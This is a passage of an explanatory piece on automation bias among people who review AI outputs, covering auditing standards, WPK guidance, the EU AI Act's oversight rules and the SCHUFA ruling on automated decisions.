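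International Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised), which applies to audits of financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2022, also lists automation bias in its explanatory material, alongside anchoring. It suggests responses such as alerting the team to situations where bias is more likely and involving more experienced colleagues, but does not require these particular steps.

Under WPK's guidance, auditors have to form their own judgement whatever software they use. For complex questions that strongly affect the outcome, they should generally carry out separate audit procedures before adopting an AI result as their own. For simple matters, a suitable system with a low error rate may provide enough evidence by itself.

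None of these texts requires reviewers to judge a case before they see a proposed answer. WPK's guidance describes checks that follow the AI's result. The auditing standards on analytical procedures let auditors see the client's figure first. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two people to verify the match separately, but both check a match the system has already proposed.

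The Act gives a small advantage to systems used after a person has decided. Article 6(3)(c) exempts from the high-risk rules some systems that look for departures from earlier decision patterns, provided they are not meant to replace or influence a "previously completed human assessment" without proper human review. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, which Laux and Ruschemeier regard as a gap in protection. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, as many benefit fraud models do.

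### Who has to show that oversight works

Providers have the clearest duty under the AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, a provider must check whether its measures make people aware of automation bias, and that deployers should share this responsibility. But the Act doesn't prescribe a test. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the best standard might be to test each oversight arrangement experimentally, but they doubt that legislators would impose the cost.

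In a financial audit, the partner in charge is responsible for the quality of the work. WPK expects auditors to document how reliable they found an AI system. For important results, it says the file should show which version they used, what they entered, what the system produced and how they assessed it. Such a record shows that someone considered the system's reliability, but not that they would have caught an error.

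A taxpayer or benefit claimant who suspects automation bias is in a weaker position. One wrong decision rarely proves it, because the official might have made the same mistake unaided. Showing a pattern takes many decisions and a reliable way of knowing which were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier think the most practical evidence would be an expert's review of the working conditions and records, including how long officials spent on each case. Timestamps could expose an examiner who approved 40 flags in an hour, but not one who read every file carefully and then accepted the flags to avoid asking a supervisor.

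Claimants may have another route under EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether an automated score had decisively shaped a later decision, even though a person had formal power to decide. A claimant relying on that reasoning would need to show that officials' decisions depended on the score, but not whether psychology or office rules caused that dependence. An approval rule or an agreement target could help to show the dependence, and it is easier to prove than a state of mind because the office has probably written it down.
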